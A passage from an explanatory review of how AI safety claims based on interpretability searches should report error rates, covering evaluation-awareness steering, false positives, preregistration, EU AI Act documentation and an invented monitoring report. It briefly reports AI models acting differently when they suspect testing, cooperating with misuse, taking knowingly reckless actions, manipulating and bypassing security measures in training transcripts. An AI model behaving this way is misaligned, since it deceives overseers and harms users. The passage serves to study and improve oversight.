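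Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with something else, such as ethical behaviour, and that steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. It considers the first explanation less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct.

Some of the card's reassuring conclusions depend on the search not having missed anything important, which is a different problem from false discoveries. Anthropic points out that steering never raised the rate of misaligned actions above that of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11% on the honeypots. With 100 scenarios, a rate of 9% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%, so the true rate could easily be higher than the older model's. A vector outside the 14 might also have had a larger effect. The researchers report that no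 features related to deception or secrecy stood out in the first search, but they call these experiments "far from airtight".

### Later system cards

Anthropic has since found similar effects in other models. The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that inhibiting evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on most other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes much the same result for that model. Anthropic again reports only modest effects on behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. A chance finding would be unlikely to recur this consistently. However, the replications are not fully independent, because the same company ran them with related methods, and an error in interpreting the vectors could recur too. Anthropic also suggests in the Opus 4.6 passage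 that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use.

Researchers often label such work as exploratory. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools. Summaries can be more definite. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its analyses indicate that the model "is aware" that certain reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. An active feature is weaker evidence than that wording suggests, because a feature for rule-breaking could respond to descriptions of rule-breaking in the text without influencing the model's decisions.

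Some newer searches look for suspicious transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged training transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception reached the 99th percentile of activity. If the percentile comes from the same set of transcripts, each feature will flag 1% of them even when nothing is wrong. This is acceptable for screening because someone can read a flagged transcript and check whether the model misbehaved. According to the notes, Anthropic found real cases of manipulation and bypassed security measures this way.

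Evaluation awareness is harder to check by reading, because the model may not mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure based on what the model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded. It requires no search over features, but it misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts its analysis of model internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

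Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by having an investigator examine each audit transcript with interpretability tools. A judge model then rated the evidence for awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness seems to have affected something the model did, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic reported scores that high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card contains little information about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

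The 43% could also include false positives. An investigator with many features to choose from may find some that seem to explain the model's behavior in almost any transcript, and the judge may accept them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about an earlier card, that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. One way to measure the false positive rate would be to give the investigator and the judge a transcript with internal measurements from a different one. Any score of 6 or more would be a false positive, since those measurements could not explain what the model did in the transcript.

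## How a safety claim should report its error rate

None of the six published claims came with an error rate for its search. Which rate is useful depends on how someone will use the claim.

### Matching the error rate to the decision

Suppose a company wants to monitor the attention heads that help a model admit that a software test failed. If the search reports a head that plays no role, the company will monitor the wrong place. If the search misses an important head, the company may wrongly assure others that its monitoring covers everything.

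The family-wise error rate (FWER) suits a claim used to support a release decision. If the safety argument depends on three named heads, one false head leaves the argument incomplete. The false discovery rate (FDR) suits a list for follow-up. If researchers will examine 40 features by hand, an FDR of 10% means roughly four wasted investigations on average, which may be worthwhile if it lets them find more real features.

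Neither rate supports a claim that a mechanism is absent. Suppose a head has a true effect of 0.2 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. A search that tests 144 heads on 20 prompts with a Bonferroni correction would miss it about 95% of the time, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that nothing is there. A claim of absence needs an upper limit on the size of the effects the search could have missed, like the one Kramár and colleagues calculated for AtP\*.

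### Checklists for uncertainty and assumptions

Asiaee offers a four-item checklist. Researchers should state the population of prompts, the population of interventions and the score. They should give a confidence sequence instead of a single estimate. If they concentrated their sampling on likely failures, they should disclose how they corrected for it. If they scanned many components, they should either correct for multiple comparisons or warn that the intervals are too optimistic.

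The checklist's weakest part is the option of giving a warning, because a reader can't tell how optimistic an interval is without knowing how many components the researchers scanned, and the checklist doesn't include that number. Elsewhere, Asiaee recommends printing the uncorrected estimates beside Bonferroni-corrected intervals, which would show the effect of the selection directly. Researchers can also use the method to certify that an effect is below a limit, so it could support claims of absence.

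A precise estimate can still measure the wrong thing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. Auditors repeat the study on held-out prompts and get similar effects, but then notice that it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare "urgent" with "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. For example, patching a component might raise the probability of both labels from 20% to 30% and make other words less likely. That effect would be real and would pass a statistical test, but it would not change the model's decision.

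Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers attach replications, criticisms and negative results to published work. It would also record which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, so that readers could see which claims to reconsider when an assumption turns out to be wrong. Lan and colleagues don't offer a specific checklist, and they warn that passing one can create a false sense of rigor.

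Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to say whether a paper's claim is causal, explain how the evidence supports it, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one of them, and say what would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, they name three assumptions: that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. A claim that a circuit fully explains a behaviour needs the first assumption, but a claim about one head's average effect doesn't.

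Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the coders in that audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one in the main text.

### Agreement between analysts

Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Mahale proposes a rule that a regulator could use to reject them. The company lists every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, citing a source for each option. It also publishes a fixed program that turns each resulting circuit into a claim. The claim is *filable* at tolerance α if

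π\* ≥ 1 − α,

where π\* is the share of settings that lead to the most common claim. In Mahale's own experiment, where 73.2% of pairs of settings disagreed, π\* was 41.1%. Even his loosest tolerance required 80%. A much vaguer statement, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9% and also failed.

Like the edge frequencies in *CIRCUS*, π\* depends on the choice of settings, so α is not a probability of error. With a π\* of 95%, two analysts who each chose a setting at random would disagree in almost 10% of cases, not 5%. With a π\* of 80%, they would disagree in 32% to 36%.

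A company could also pass by making its claim less informative. In Mahale's experiment, reporting only circuits with 5,000 or more edges would have given a π\* of 100%, but so would reporting random circuits of that size. A regulator should therefore require π\* to be clearly higher than it would be for random circuits of the same size.

Another weakness is that Mahale calculated π\* only from settings that produced a circuit. If "no circuit found" counted as an outcome, it would be the most common one, at 52%, and the leading claim's share would drop from 41% to about 20%. His protocol requires the company to disclose how many runs it discarded, but those runs don't count against the claim.

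### What EU law requires

Mahale designed the rule for the EU's AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, a provider must prepare technical documentation before such a system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Four of its requirements could apply to evidence about a model's internals:

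- the general logic of the system and its algorithms (point 2(b));
- the technical measures that help users interpret its outputs (point 2(e));
- the testing procedures, data and metrics, with test logs and signed, dated reports (point 2(g));
- an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate (point 4).

None of these points mentions circuits or an error rate for a search, and a provider could probably describe a system's general logic without any mechanistic interpretability. Annex IV therefore doesn't require circuit evidence. Mahale's rule is a proposal for judging such evidence if a provider files it. The records of a circuit search would fit naturally under point 2(g).

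The documentation duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for systems related to the regulated products in Annex I. It left Annex IV unchanged, but smaller companies may now provide the information in a simplified form. The law's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists delays in preparing technical standards among the reasons for the changes. The Commission can amend Annex IV as technology develops, so it could add a requirement for error rates. The Act covers general-purpose models, the subject of most system cards, in a separate chapter.

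### Registering the analysis in advance

*Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses, analysis and decision rules before seeing the data. It lets readers see the failures as well as the successes. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models keep during pretraining, lists all 42 of its registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. The researchers also trained networks with three more random seeds and did not examine the results, saving them for a later replication. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automatic scores for interpretability, reports one registered test as "not shown".

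A registration also needs a rule for deviations from the plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) had a rule that any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only". The researchers recorded one deviation and reduced all their claims accordingly.

Preregistration protects less when the data come from an existing model, because a researcher can run the analysis privately and then register the version that worked. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest running the registered analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, in two tasks where the true effect was zero. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other.

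Chance could explain much of the result for the second task, which asked models to pick the day, out of two, when a person had eaten less. A false finding meant that at least 53% of about 100 answers named the second day. Random guessing would reach that figure about 31% of the time, so chance alone would keep about 69% of such findings from recurring. The protocol still blocks them, but this may be due more to the use of fresh answers than to any difference between the models.

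A claim about particular heads can't be tested on the next model, which will have different heads, but it can be tested on new prompts. After the company registers its analysis, an outside evaluator can generate prompts that the company has never seen.

### The items a report needs

Each existing proposal covers part of what a reader needs to judge a claim from a search.

| Item | Why it matters | Who asks for it |
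|---|---|---|
| Population of prompts | The error rate applies only to prompts of this kind | Asiaee |
| Null hypothesis, threshold, metric and intervention | Changing any of them can change the answer | Asiaee, except for the null and threshold |
| Candidates tested at each level, including abandoned searches | More candidates produce more chance findings | Mahale, in part |
| Rule for selecting sites | Selection inflates the estimated effects | Preregistration |
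| Error rate, and the level it covers | A low rate for layers and heads together can hide a high rate among heads | Asiaee, in part |
| Data used for confirmation | Reusing the search data repeats its luck | Thomas and colleagues |
| Power | A weak search can't support a claim of absence | None directly |
| Stability under other choices | Another competent analyst might reach a different conclusion | Mahale |

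### A model report

The following report is invented. It concerns the monitor described earlier and a model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, 384 heads in total.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which heads the monitor will watch |
| Population | Coding reports in which a test failed, from 80 templates drawn at random from a pool of 2,000 |
| Effect | Average fall in the logit of "failed" minus the logit of "passed" when the head receives its activation from a report of a successful test |
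| Null hypothesis | The head's average effect is at most 0.1 logits, a change of about 11% in the odds |
| Search | 24 layers, then all 80 heads in the five strongest layers, on 200 prompts from 40 templates |
| Abandoned search | 24 layers and 64 heads, on the same 40 templates, with altered prompts that turned out to be ungrammatical |
| Selection rule | The six heads with the largest average effects |
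| Confirmation | 1,000 prompts from the other 40 templates, which an outside evaluator released after the company registered the analysis |
| Error rate | FWER of 5% for the six heads, with no claim about layers |
| Power | 80% for a head with a true effect of 0.22 logits |
| Stability | 12 settings: three kinds of replacement activation, two sets of altered prompts and two versions of the metric |

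The test treats each template's average as one observation. These averages have a standard deviation of 0.22 logits, so with 40 templates the standard error is 0.035. With a Bonferroni correction for six heads, an estimate must be at least about 0.19 logits to pass, which is 2.5 standard errors above 0.1.

| Head | Estimated effect | Lower confidence limit | Confirmed? | Settings in which it passes |
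|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.32 | Yes | 12 of 12 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.24 | Yes | 12 of 12 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.18 | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.13 | Yes | 7 of 12 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.06 | No | 3 of 12 |
| F | 0.04 | −0.05 | No | 0 of 12 |

Head D passes the main test, but its result depends heavily on the settings, so the company leaves it out of the claim. This can't raise the FWER, because removing a head can't add a false discovery. The claim that A, B and C all contribute holds in 11 of 12 settings (92%), above the 90% that a 10% tolerance requires.

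The company also wants to know whether the monitor ignores any important head, so it patches the 378 unselected heads on the confirmation prompts. The largest estimated effect in either direction is 0.17 logits, for a head in a layer that the search had dropped. Adding 1.7 standard errors gives a limit of 0.23 logits, which corresponds to a change of about 26% in the odds. With 95% confidence, none of the 378 heads has a larger average effect. Like Kramár and colleagues' limit, this limit needs no correction for the number of heads. But it takes 378,000 of the 384,000 patched runs in the confirmation stage, far more than the claim about A, B and C needs.

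The company could then write: "On coding reports of this kind, heads A, B and C each shift the choice between 'failed' and 'passed' by more than 0.1 logits on average. None of the 378 heads outside our shortlist shifts it by more than 0.23." Each sentence has a 5% chance of error, so both are true with at least 90% confidence. The report should add that D, E and F remain unresolved and that several heads together could have a larger effect. The company would need to test the monitor separately to find out whether it would catch a false report.

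### Three objections

An FDR is an average and doesn't give the probability that a particular claim is true. Neither does an FWER or a p-value. That probability also depends on what share of the candidates are active. Suppose a test at the 0.05 level detects 80% of active heads. About 86% of the heads that pass are false discoveries if 1% of the candidates are active, and about 6% are if half are active. A confirmation stage helps because its candidates have already done well once, so a larger share of them are likely to be active. The report should also give each head's estimate and confidence limit, since the weakest head on a list is usually more likely to be false than the strongest. Closed testing can also put an upper confidence bound on the number of false discoveries in the specific list being reported.

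*Analysts can't count every informal look at the data, but they don't need to if they confirm the result on fresh prompts.* In the model report, the company could have tried a hundred searches on the first 40 templates without affecting the FWER of the confirmation. But it has to count every analysis that used the confirmation prompts, and every similar claim that it tried to confirm. A company that tests 20 false claims separately at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of confirming at least one, if the tests are independent. AI agents make it much easier to run many searches. A speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that agents can already search for circuits when asked, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting their work. However, software can log every run an agent makes, which is hard to do for a person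 looking at plots.

With a fixed number of prompts, correcting for multiple tests reduces power, which matters because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. Researchers can make up for the lost power if they can generate more prompts. Testing 384 heads with a Bonferroni correction takes about 3.3 times as many prompts per head as testing each at the 0.05 level, for the same 80% chance of detecting a given active head. A looser threshold is also reasonable for a first screen. Without correction, the 384 tests would produce about 19 false alarms on average if almost no heads were active, and a team looking for one dangerous head might gladly check them all. The report should then state the expected number of false alarms and call the results leads. An uncorrected search that finds nothing still can't show that the model is safe, because even a lenient test can miss a dangerous head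 if it uses too few prompts.
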